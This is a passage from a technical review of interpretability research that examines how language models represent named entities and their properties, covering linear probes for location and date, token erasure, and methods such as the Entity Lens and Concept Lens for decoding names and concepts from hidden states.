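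The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. A hidden layer of 256 neurons can reproduce any of these linear probes exactly, since a score $s$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$. When the nonlinear probe does worse, the cause must be its training, probably overfitting. With more training data, it might have gained more.

### The text around the name

Gurnee and Tegmark then changed the text around the names. Asking for the fact, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of" followed by the place, made little or no difference. Hints that a place was in the United States or New York did not help much either. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they had expected. A probe can therefore lose accuracy even when the tokenisation of the name hasn't changed.

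Writing names in full capitals also lowered the scores, though by less. Gurnee and Tegmark think that capitals interfere with detokenisation. This test is the closest the study comes to an experiment on tokenisation, because it changes the tokens but not the entity or its fame. However, the model has probably also seen "DANTE ALIGHIERI" far less often than "Dante Alighieri". Gurnee and Tegmark did not compare names that gained many tokens with names that gained few, so the effect of the extra tokens remains unknown.

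They suggest that probing at a headline's full stop improved the scores because the model stores some summary of a sentence there. Headlines are usually sentences, but "Eiffel Tower" is only a name, so adding a full stop after it may not help.

### Held-out countries and entity types

A high score on the world map need not mean that the model represents latitude. Suppose the hidden state had one coordinate $x_c$ for each country $c$, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could predict latitude as

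$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, x_c$$

where $\bar{y}_c$ is the average latitude of the country's places in the training set. It would put every French town at the same point in the middle of France, and would still get a good $R^2$ because most of the variation in latitude is between countries. The model would represent only countries, and the probe would have learned the map from its training labels.

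Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out all the places in one country during training and then testing the probe on them. They did the same with states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. In a second test they left out a whole type of entity, such as natural landmarks. They measured proximity error, the share of all entities whose predicted positions are closer to the right answer than the prediction for the entity itself. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the 70B model:

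| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out | Error with entity type in training | Error with entity type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
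| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving a century out of the training data made almost no difference to the error on historical figures, but leaving out a country more than doubled the error on the world map. Even then, the error stayed well below chance level. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location. They point out that the model could instead have features for areas that don't follow national borders. For example, a feature for the Balkans would help a probe place Albania without any Albanian training examples.

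Using the same places, Barenholtz later subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and checked how well the remainders agreed. He found that probes on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B ordered places poorly within a country. Overall, they did much better than averaged static word vectors, but mostly because they put more places in the right country. Much of the high $R^2$ on the world map therefore probably comes from placing names in the right country. The static vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, so the words in a name can produce a moderate score without any language model.

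The test with entity types is also useful because many landmarks end in a generic word, such as "Sea" or "Bridge", while many cities end in a piece of their own name. A last-token probe trained mainly on one kind could easily fail on the other. The errors rose only modestly for places, which suggests that the probe depends on more than the final word. Songs, films and books transferred worst. The probes still put them in roughly the right order, and Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the errors to a constant offset, since the different types of work come from different periods.

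They also looked for evidence that the model uses these properties. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works. When they fixed its activation at different values in prompts ending "was written in 19", the model's prediction for the next digit changed. This is good evidence that the neuron can affect predicted dates. But because they fixed the neuron at every token of the prompt, the result doesn't show that the model reads the date from the last token of the title.

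### Follow-up studies

Several papers from 2026 return to these questions, mostly with the same data and models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also reads the last token in Llama-2-7B. Its probe searches for curved functions of a date or location that can be read linearly, so the model need not store the year or latitude itself. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examines the geography result and three other well-known probing studies, and finds that the input text alone largely explains some of the claims. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) uses output embeddings without access to a model's internal layers, so it can't show at which layer a property becomes readable.

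The rise until about the middle layers is well established for Llama-2 and Pythia, both from 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of experiments on a recent generative model, so the same rise is only a reasonable guess for current models.

### How a model combines an athlete's names

These probes can show that a location is readable at the end of a name, but not how it got there. The 2023 Google DeepMind study of athletes traces that process in Pythia 2.8B for one property, the athlete's sport. The team gave the model an example sentence about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by an athlete's name and the start of the same sentence, and examined how it produced "baseball", "basketball" or "football".

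The first two layers combine the first name and surname. At each position, the first MLP in Pythia receives only the embedding of the token at that position, so it works as a second embedding table. Attention then copies the vectors for the first name to the position of the surname. Disabling attention in either layer prevented the model from recalling the sport.

The next five MLPs map the combined names to a sport. Attention is nearly unnecessary at this stage. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average over the dataset.

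Finally, attention heads in later layers copy the sport from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 was especially important. The team multiplied this head's weights by the model's output weights for the three sports to get a linear probe that needed no training. At layer 16, this probe gave the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes. Its accuracy was already about 90 per cent at layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8.

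This probe's weights are the ones the model uses to produce its answer. Its success is therefore much better evidence that the model uses the sport information at the last token of the name than the success of a trained probe, which may find a direction the model doesn't use.

The sport was also fairly readable when the team gave the model a name preceded only by a start-of-sequence marker. When the team combined this change with the averaged attention, accuracy was still 85 per cent at layer 6 and up to 94 per cent when they included more layers. This does not necessarily conflict with the effect of random tokens in Llama-2, because the DeepMind team removed helpful text, while Gurnee and Tegmark added distracting text. The two studies also used different models and properties.

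For some athletes, the layer 16 head attended to the second-to-last token. The team guesses that the model can sometimes identify an athlete early, for example from four tokens of a five-token name, and looks up the sport there. They think this partly explains why their last-token probe missed 2 per cent of the athletes. This also suggests that last-token probes may sometimes miss a property that is readable one token earlier, at least in long names.

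All these accuracies were measured on athletes whose sport the model could already identify. The team started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above one half. They set this threshold to exclude lucky guesses, noting that if the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 of the guesses would be right. A probe would probably do worse on less familiar athletes.

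### What the athlete study could not explain

The Google DeepMind team had hoped to work out how the five MLPs recognise a pair of names, and thinks it mostly failed. It found several problems with the simplest idea, which was that individual neurons each detect particular pairs, such as "Michael" with "Jordan", as a single ReLU can, and directly add every fact the model has stored about that person.

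- The MLPs depend on one another. When the team cut the connections between them, performance dropped, although neurons that work independently should not have been affected.
- Different facts about the same person depend on different neurons. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
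- Neurons that affect the answer directly do only part of the combining themselves. The team measured how much more strongly such neurons respond to a full name than one would expect from its two parts. For the median neuron, its own nonlinearity accounted for about 23 per cent of this extra response, and the rest came from earlier layers.

A second idea was that the early MLPs scramble the sum of the names, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith get nearly unrelated vectors, and the later MLPs look up the facts. The strict version predicts that the athlete's sport is unreadable during the scrambling and then suddenly becomes readable. The team trained probes on 80 per cent of the names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The team rejected the strict version but thinks a looser one may be partly true, though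 it considers the looser version very hard to test.

The team found one neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players. Its activation is higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89.3 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responds to unrelated text on Wikipedia, and most of the computation is spread over many neurons.

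Because the rise is smooth, there may be no single layer at which a name becomes an entity. Probes at layers 4 and 8 can give quite different scores for the same athletes. The simple sum of names is established only for two-token names. The team suspected that something similar would work for longer names but did not test it.

### Properties as directions in conceptual spaces

People often write down facts such as locations and sports, but they rarely state how sweet a banana tastes. Cognitive scientists describe such properties with conceptual spaces, geometric models in which each direction represents a property, such as sweetness for food or hue for colours. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) tried to obtain these spaces from language models without labelled examples of the property.

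To represent a banana, they put the phrase "food item banana" into a prompt that asks for a one-word description of the term, and took the vector at the prompt's last token. The prompt continues after the name, so this is a later-token readout. Every prompt ends with the same word, whether the name has one token or six, so the final token's own embedding is the same for every food, and any information that distinguishes the foods has to reach that position through attention.

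They represented sweetness with the vector for "a very sweet food", a description of a prototype. An entity's score for property $f$ is the inner product $e \cdot v_f$, where $e$ is the entity's vector and $v_f$ is the vector for the property's description. This is a linear readout like a probe, but its weights come from a description rather than from training on labelled foods.

Scoring foods along a direction taken from general descriptions worked poorly at first. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the scores put pairs of foods in the right order 53.5 per cent of the time on average over six taste properties, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the vectors for general descriptions lying in a different part of the space from the vectors for particular foods. The low accuracy is weak evidence about whether sweetness is linearly readable,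 because the description may give the wrong direction and a probe trained on labelled foods might find a better one in the same vectors.

They then fine-tuned the model with 123 properties generated by GPT-4o. Each came with seven entities that have the property and four descriptions that do not fit them. For "long river", the entities included the Nile and the Amazon, and one of the wrong descriptions was "short river". If $c$ is the mean vector of the seven entities, $v_0$ the vector for the right description and $v_1, \dots, v_4$ those for the wrong ones, the training minimises

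$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_0 \cdot c / T)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} \exp(v_k \cdot c / T)}$$

where $T$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the descriptions. This pulls the right description towards its entities and pushes the wrong ones away. Average accuracy on taste rose from 53.5 to 72.4 per cent, although the training examples did not focus on taste. Adding a second objective, based on rankings of rocks, odours and music, gave 72.6 per cent, and significance tests found no consistent benefit from it.

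This procedure changes the model's weights, so it is not probing in the usual sense. The 72.4 per cent figure is for the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may have created some of the structure being read. Kumar and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and learning only a rotation to align the descriptions with the entities, but the results were consistently worse.

In an earlier paper, *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) used a method closer to an ordinary supervised readout. They asked the model questions such as "Is River Thames among the longest rivers?" and applied a linear layer to the final hidden state to get a score $w(e)$ for the entity $e$. They trained on pairs of entities, modelling the probability that $e_i$ ranks above $e_j$ as $\sigma(w(e_i) - w(e_j))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.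 What the model learned about some properties carried over to others to some extent. But here too they fine-tuned the model together with the linear layer.

The 2025 paper also tested embedding models, such as E5-Mistral and LLM2Vec, which are generative language models trained further to produce one useful vector for a whole text. Before fine-tuning by Kumar and colleagues, three of these models scored between 50.5 and 62.5 per cent on taste. Afterwards all three scored just under 70 per cent, while the ordinary generative models scored between 67.9 and 72.7. Embedding training changes the hidden states, so a property that is easy to read from an embedding model may not be easy to read from the generative model it came from.

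Results for other properties were mixed. The fine-tuned Llama-3 model correctly ordered 78.3 per cent of pairs of objects by height, but only 58.4 per cent by mass. On two sets of numerical facts from Wikidata, such as the lengths of rivers, it ordered 65.6 and 68.6 per cent of pairs correctly. These pairwise accuracies are not comparable with the $R^2$ values for Llama-2.

The model greatly overestimated the sweetness of "coffee with sugar", the saltiness of "radish with salt" and the fattiness of "broccoli with cream". In each of these multi-token names, one word seems to have dominated the vector for the whole phrase, as it might in a sum of word vectors.

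On a test of picking the recipe that fits a request, comparing vectors gave the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, while Llama-3 scored 89.4 per cent when Kumar and colleagues asked it the questions directly. The vectors came from a fine-tuned version of the model and the wording differed slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a single vector and an inner product miss much of what the model can work out from the text.

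### Token count, fame and spelling

None of these studies varies the number of tokens in an entity's name while holding all else constant. Byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings fewer tokens, so names with many tokens tend to be rare. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B answers questions more accurately when the entity is more frequent, and also when the particular spelling of its name is more frequent. Probes could therefore score lower on names with many tokens only because the model encodes less information about the entities.

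Name length also varies with the type of entity. A bridge or railway station usually has a longer name than a city, and the name often ends in a generic word that can itself hint at the entity's properties. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their data had many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so a probe could learn to associate the word "station" with British coordinates.

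No published study appears to report how property-probe scores vary with token count among names matched for frequency. Some recent work on last-token vectors explicitly leaves the question open. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes for the spelling of words without separating single-token words from multi-token ones, and warns that the last-token readout may differ between them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) splits words artificially to study detokenisation, but has to exclude words that the tokeniser always splits, since these have no single-token version for comparison.

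The closest thing to a breakdown by token count comes from research on speech. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (2025) estimates how much information words carry about prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, using the last-token vector for words with several tokens. The estimate changed when the study excluded words above a token limit, so the mix of words with more or fewer tokens can affect a result based on last-token vectors. But excluding words with many tokens also removes many rare words, so the change may have little to do with tokenisation.

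Evidence from models' answers, rather than probes, suggests that splitting a name into more tokens does not necessarily hurt performance. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested three models on recognising Arab place names and answering questions about them. The models did better on names with several tokens than on single-token names, especially when the single token was also an ordinary Arabic word. This may be because a name split into several tokens is easier to tell apart from other words.

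A first test with probes would not need new data, because Gurnee and Tegmark already paired their world places with Wikipedia page views. One could compare two-, three- and four-token names of the same entity type with similar numbers of views. Errors in kilometres would be a better measure than $R^2$, which also depends on how widely the places in each group are spread. Page views only roughly measure how often a name appears in training text, and matching on them would not control for spelling.

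## Recovering the name itself from a single vector

A property probe recovers one fact from the vector at the end of a name, and researchers have also tried to recover the name itself. Linear probes can no longer recover the name's tokens after the first few layers, but a language model can often write out the whole name from a single middle-layer vector, especially if the name is common.

### Token erasure

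Feucht and colleagues trained a linear probe $p_i^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$ and offset $i$ to predict the token at position $t+i$ from the hidden state at position $t$. Offset 0 is the current token, −1 is the previous token, and 1 is the next token. For example, given the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probe with offset −1 should predict "Star".

They trained probes for five offsets, from −3 to 1, on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. A probe for Llama-2-7b chooses among about 32,000 tokens, so it has about 131 million weights, but each token appears only 13 times on average in its training data.

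They then tested the probes on the last tokens of 5,063 names from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the statements that Llama-2-7b completed correctly, so the results apply to entities for which the model gets at least one fact right.

At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy at identifying that token and the ones before it fell quickly over the early layers. Other tokens in the same prompts showed no such drop. On ordinary text from the Pile, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. Some loss of information about the input is therefore normal in a model that predicts the next token, but the loss at the end of a name, called erasure, is much sharper.

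The drop seems to depend on where the name begins and ends. It was smaller at the first and middle tokens of names. For one-token names, the probes recovered the preceding token, which is not part of the name, almost 100 per cent of the time. Names of two and three tokens showed the usual erasure pattern. Feucht and colleagues also found erasure in ordinary words that the tokeniser splits and in named entities from Wikipedia, and they found it in Llama-3-8b as well. They suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*.

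They checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training. If so, accuracy should also have dropped at the first and middle tokens of names, but it did not. The test names were also about as rare in the probes' training text as the other sequences.

Another possible explanation is that the model stores "Star" in a different form at the end of a name. The probes were trained on general text, so they use directions that work for tokens in general and would miss this form. Probes trained only on the last tokens of names might do better, and this would be closer to how researchers train property probes.

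### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for any sequence of tokens. They first measured how much probability a probe assigns to the correct token at layer 1 and at layer 9, and took the difference:

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}(t+i) - P^{(9)}(t+i)$$

A sequence of $n$ tokens, from position $p$ to position $q$, then gets the score

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

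where $s(t,i)$ is 1 if the predicted token is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before it. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens become hard to read and the tokens before it do not.

Llama-2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". With invented values for the drops, the score compares the whole word with the fragment "gary" as follows:

| Probe reads | Probe predicts | Drop | Sign for "Calgary" | Sign for "gary" |
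|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ary" | "ary" | 0.9 | + | + |
| "ary" | "g" | 0.8 | + | + |
| "ary" | "Cal" | 0.7 | + | − |
| "g" | "Cal" | 0.4 | + | − |
| "g" | Token before "Cal" | 0.1 | − | − |
| "Cal" | Token before "Cal" | 0.1 | − | Not used |
| "Cal" | Two tokens before "Cal" | 0.1 | − | Not used |

The whole word scores $(0.9+0.8+0.7+0.4-0.3)/7 = 0.36$. The fragment scores only $(0.9+0.8-0.7-0.4-0.1)/5 = 0.10$, because the loss of "Cal" now counts against it.

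Dividing by the number of terms does not fully remove the effect of length, because three of the terms always concern tokens outside the sequence. If every token inside became completely unreadable and nothing changed outside, a two-token sequence would score 2/5 = 0.4 and a four-token sequence 6/9 = 0.67. Yet "storm", as two tokens, scores 0.716, near the top of one of the lists that Feucht and colleagues extracted. By the formula, this is possible only if the tokens before "storm" became easier to read between layers 1 and 9, so a high score can reflect more than erasure.

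Feucht and colleagues used the score to try to extract a model's "implicit vocabulary", the multi-token sequences that the model treats as units. Their algorithm scores every sequence in a document and selects sequences from the highest score down, skipping any that overlap one already selected. They ran it on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once.

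For Llama-2-7b, this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9 per cent were split words or multi-token named entities. The list includes "North Dakota", "Czech Republic" and "Mediterranean", and also "enn State", which is missing its "P". The method found only 1.6 per cent of the split words and 1.6 per cent of the named entities in the articles.

For Llama-3-8b, the list had about 900 sequences, and only 5 per cent were split words or named entities. The method found about 0.1 per cent or less of the split words and named entities in the text. Its sequences include "Chuck Liddell", a fighter's name, but also "its population was" and "order of the NK". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model with a larger token vocabulary forms larger units, such as stock phrases. This could be true, but nobody has an independent list of the units in Llama-3, so it is hard to tell whether the model forms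 larger units or the method failed.

Erasure is thus clear on average in both models, but the score detects individual names poorly. A low score for one name is almost no evidence that the model fails to combine its tokens.

### Generating the name with a learned prompt vector

A linear probe for tokens has to predict each piece of the name separately, but the language model can already generate names. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand and colleagues used the model itself as the decoder.

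They took the hidden state $h_n^{(\ell)}$ at the last token of a name in a news sentence. They then gave this vector to the same model as an input, in place of a token embedding, followed by a learned vector $\theta_\ell$. The model's task was to write the name, token by token. Training left the model unchanged and adjusted only the learned vector, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{\text{names}} \log P\big(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid h_n^{(\ell)}, \theta_\ell\big)$$

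Morand and colleagues call $\theta_\ell$ a task vector because it works as an instruction to write the name. Each layer has its own task vector, which is the same for every name. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.5 billion parameters, the vector has 2,560 coordinates. It could hardly store the 7,820 different names in the training data, so the information that distinguishes one name from another has to come from the hidden state.

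Morand and colleagues tested six Pythia models and three Phi models on names from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in news text. The Pythia tokeniser splits 87 per cent of the test names into two or more tokens. The best model reproduced up to about 65 per cent of the names exactly, using vectors from the middle layers.

Exact matching is a strict test. The model gets no credit for "New York City" if the text had "NYC", and it has to get every token right. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of writing each token correctly, it would write 73 per cent of three-token names correctly but only 53 per cent of six-token names.

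Many of the errors were close. Given the vector for "Roberto Mancini", Phi-2 wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another name from Italian football. "Kim Pan Keun" became "Lee Dong-kook", and "Gunn Margit Andreassen" became "Ingrid Bjørnson". The vectors apparently contained something about the person's nationality but not enough to identify the person. A probe for nationality could therefore succeed on a vector even when the model cannot recover the name from it.

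Morand and colleagues tested whether this ability is specific to names by training new task vectors to recover arbitrary three-token sequences from the last token's vector. Phi-2 reproduced at most 9 per cent of these sequences correctly. They conclude that language models represent entities in a special way, beyond keeping a record of recent tokens.

The control only partly supports this, because names are much easier to guess than arbitrary sequences. A model that recovers "Mancini" and an Italian football context can fill in "Roberto" from its training. A control with common phrases that are not names, such as "on the other hand", would separate the two explanations better.

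Phi-2 wrote 33 per cent of the names correctly from the static embedding of the last token alone, before any layer had run. Single-token names probably account for less than half of these. For the rest, the model must have guessed the earlier tokens from the last one. 33 per cent is therefore a better baseline than zero for the 64 per cent that Phi-2 reached in the middle layers.

### Letting the model see the text

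Morand and colleagues repeated the test with the original sentence placed before the vector. Using vectors from layer 20, Phi-2 then wrote 93 per cent of the names exactly. The model can copy the name from the sentence, so the vector only has to indicate which name to copy and where it starts and ends. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much of the name the vector contains.

Even with the sentence in view, Phi-2 recovered only 19 per cent of the arbitrary three-token sequences. It had to find a token and copy it with the two before it. Because these sequences have no natural boundaries, the model in effect had to count back three tokens. Finding the boundary seems to be easy for names. This fits with the erasure results, where the boundaries of a name also mattered.

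Task vectors partly transferred between the two settings. The vector trained with the sentence in the context still recovered 41 per cent of names without it. The vector trained without the sentence dropped from 64 to 15 per cent when the sentence was in the context. A random vector recovered none in either setting. The two tasks seem to share some, but not all, of the model's computation.

### Frequency and length

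Morand and colleagues separated the effect of token count from that of rarity by sorting the test names both by number of tokens and by frequency in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Frequency mattered more than length. They report in a poster on the same work that the models reconstruct very frequent names exactly, regardless of length.

This is the most direct evidence so far that splitting a name into many tokens does not in itself prevent a model from representing it well. The weak effect of length is more impressive because exact matching should have put long names at a disadvantage even if their vectors were equally good.

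But the comparison depends on names that are both long and common, and there are few of these. Morand and colleagues left out combinations of length and frequency that had fewer than five names. The finding is also about recovering names, so it may not hold for probes that read latitude or year of death.

For rare names, the last vector often does not contain enough information to recover the whole name, and the model has to copy it from the text. Morand and colleagues also optimised vectors directly, starting from noise, and found vectors from which the model would write almost any name of reasonable length, so a single vector has enough room. Models evidently don't store rare names this way when they can attend to the text.

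### Averaging, cleaning, and related entities

Morand and colleagues then tested in Phi-2 whether another vector would work better than the one at the last token. They tried averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in the name. They also tried passing the vector through a trained linear map, $Wh + b$, meant to remove noise from the surrounding text, and they call the result a cleaned representation.

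Both changes made names easier to recover. Averaging helped most at the embedding layer, where it raised exact matches from 33 to 51 per cent. This average loses token order, so the model wrote "ITALY" as "YALIT". The last token in the middle layers gave more exact matches than this average, up to 64 per cent, so it contains more than a sum of the name's embeddings.

The gain from cleaning is harder to interpret. For Phi-2, the matrix $W$ has about 6.6 million weights, compared with 2,560 for a task vector, so the map might learn something about the names in the training set as well as how to remove noise.

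The same vectors did worse on a test of facts. Following earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to train a linear map from the vector for a landmark to the vector for its country. They then had the model write out the country from the predicted vector. With the ordinary last-token vector, the model named the right country for 74 per cent of the test landmarks. Averaging or cleaning the vectors first lowered this figure, and a test with people and their native languages gave similar results.

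The best vector for recovering an entity's name is not necessarily the best for recovering its properties. Averaging over the tokens includes the earlier ones, which help with spelling, but it dilutes a property such as the entity's country if that property is readable mainly at the last token. Someone choosing a pooling rule for a property probe should therefore test it on that property rather than rely on name recovery scores.

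### The Entity Lens

A trained task vector can be applied to any token's hidden state, whether or not the token is part of a name. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. It extends the logit lens, an older method that multiplies a hidden state by the model's output weights to show which single token it makes most likely.

They applied the lens to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2. At the token "Lights", the lens gave "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", it gave "Eiffel Tower" in the last layer. Neither "Paris" nor "Eiffel Tower" appears in the phrase, so the lens cannot have copied them.

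These examples are suggestive, but the task vector always prompts the model for a name, so the model tends to produce one even where there is none to find. The lens gave "U.S. News & World Report" at the embedding of "The", before the model had processed anything else. In the last layer, the vector at "landmark" mainly predicts what comes next, so "Eiffel Tower" may be a likely continuation of the phrase, whether or not the model has identified the landmark.

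The lens also does not show a particular layer at which the model completes an entity. Morand and colleagues tested this by switching off one attention or MLP block at a time and measuring how much the vector at the end of the name changed. Only switching off blocks in the first layer made a large difference. This agrees with the smooth rise in accuracy that the Google DeepMind team found for athletes.

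### Why a name can be generated after its tokens become unreadable

Feucht and colleagues found that a name's tokens become hard to read from the vector at its last token. Morand and colleagues found that a model can often write the name from such a vector. These findings can both be true if, for example, the vector at "Wars" has one strong component for *Star Wars* by layer 9 and only faint traces of the two tokens. The model learned in training how to write the title, so it could produce "Star" and "Wars" from that component.

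In principle, a linear probe could do this too, but it would need a large weight from the *Star Wars* component to the token "Star". It could learn this weight only from examples, and Feucht and colleagues found that the median test name never occurred in the probes' training text. A probe that had not seen the name in training would fail to recover "Star" even if the vector identified *Star Wars* perfectly.

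One error that Morand and colleagues list fits this account well. Given the vector for "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", the current name of the same city. The vector apparently identified the city but not which of its two names was in the text. Other errors, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS", suggest that some vectors still contain pieces of the spelling. This difference could arise if models erase the tokens of familiar names more than those of unfamiliar ones, but Feucht and colleagues tested only names that the model knew.

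The two studies don't show how far this account holds within a single model, because one used Llama models and CounterFact, and the other used Pythia and Phi models and news text. Their decoders also differ, since the model used as a decoder is nonlinear and was trained on far more text than the linear probes. A better test would apply both decoders to the same vectors in the same model, and train the linear probe on many examples of each name in different sentences.

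A vector may still represent an entity even when the tokens of its name can't be read from it. In Llama-2-7b, at least, property-probe scores for location and date rise over roughly the same early layers in which token scores fall.

### Reading out concepts that the text does not name

Gong and colleagues went further in August 2026 and tried to read out concepts that never appear in the text. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably has to represent "black hole" before it can produce that answer.

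J-lens, which supplied the reference directions in the earlier split-word test, ranks only single tokens for a given hidden state. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked "black" eighth for this prompt, but "black" could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". The Concept Lens method finds the complete concept in two steps.

First, the model proposes candidates. It receives the prompt and a highly ranked token such as "black", and completes the token into phrases. Second, the method computes a vector $v_C$ for each candidate $C$ by having the model process the candidate before an unrelated sentence, as in the split-word test. It then compares this vector with the hidden state $h$:

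$$G_C(h) \propto \big\langle \mathrm{unit}\big(N(J v_C)\big),\; N(J h) \big\rangle$$

Here $J$ is a matrix that estimates how a hidden state affects the final layer, $N$ is the model's final normalisation, and "unit" scales a vector to length one. Ordinary tokens get scores the same way, from their unembeddings, so "black hole" is ranked against every token in the vocabulary.

For a given hidden state, $N$ divides all the scores by the same number, so the ranking depends only on a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$. The second step is therefore a linear readout. Its weights come from how the model processes each candidate, and it needs no training on labelled examples of the concept.

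Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that each require an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. A prompt counted as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a broad middle range. The main baseline was Template Lens, with stored vectors for a fixed list of 38,400 concepts. They also tried replacing J-lens with R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. The table gives the percentage of successes, first for the complete methods and then with the right concept added to the candidates.

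| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens | R-lens, concept supplied | Template Lens, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 90.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 81.8 | 80.8 |

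Template Lens did badly mainly because its candidate list contained only 25.7 per cent of the concepts. When both methods had the right concept among their candidates, the gap was much smaller, and for the largest model it nearly disappeared. Concept Lens's main weakness is also finding candidates.

The first step is limited evidence about the hidden state, because the model is given the whole prompt and can infer the concept from the text. Given the prompt and the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9 per cent of the time on average. Without information from the lens, they proposed the right concept for 43 to 71 per cent of the prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without that information than with it.

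Gong and colleagues therefore also compared ways of ranking a fixed set of candidates, using only prompts for which the model had proposed the right concept by itself. With R-lens, their score ranked the right concept in the top ten 85 to 98 per cent of the time. Ranking the candidates by how likely the model was to write them, without using the hidden state, did so 71 to 88 per cent of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 90.0 and 88.1 per cent. The comparison favoured their score, because it counted the best result over many layers while the likelihood gave only one ranking.

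A better test of whether the readout depends on the hidden state is to replace that state with one from a paired prompt about a different concept, while keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of concepts ranked in the top ten from 71.1 to 0.7 per cent, and the share fell to about 10 per cent or less in all five models. This is strong evidence that the ranking reflects the hidden state, at least for the 98 to 204 pairs per model in which both concepts were among the candidates.

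Gong and colleagues also looked at 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token, such as two that both begin with "black". Their method distinguished the concepts in both prompts for 19 to 26 of the pairs, depending on the model. The first token's direction alone can't distinguish any of them. Averaging the directions of all the tokens distinguished 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 for their method. The average distinguished only 7 pairs in each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, where their method distinguished 26 and 19 respectively.

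### Changing the answer by swapping concepts

Gong and colleagues also tested whether these vectors affect the model's answers. They took two prompts whose answers are the same kind of fact about different concepts. While the model processed one prompt, they removed that prompt's concept direction from the hidden states and added the other's. They counted a swap as clean if the other prompt's answer entered the ten most likely continuations and the original answer dropped out.

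With the vectors from Concept Lens, 15.7 to 59.4 per cent of swaps were clean, depending on the model and the lens, compared with 1.4 to 9.8 per cent with Template Lens and at most 1.6 per cent when random directions of the same size were added. This is good evidence that a single vector for a multi-token concept can steer the model towards the matching answer.

It is less clear whether the model uses the same directions when nobody intervenes. Removing the original concept's direction without adding another left the original answer in the top ten only 30 to 43 per cent of the time, which suggests the direction mattered. But the random control only added a direction, so we don't know how often the answer would stay in the top ten if some other direction were removed at the same layers and positions.

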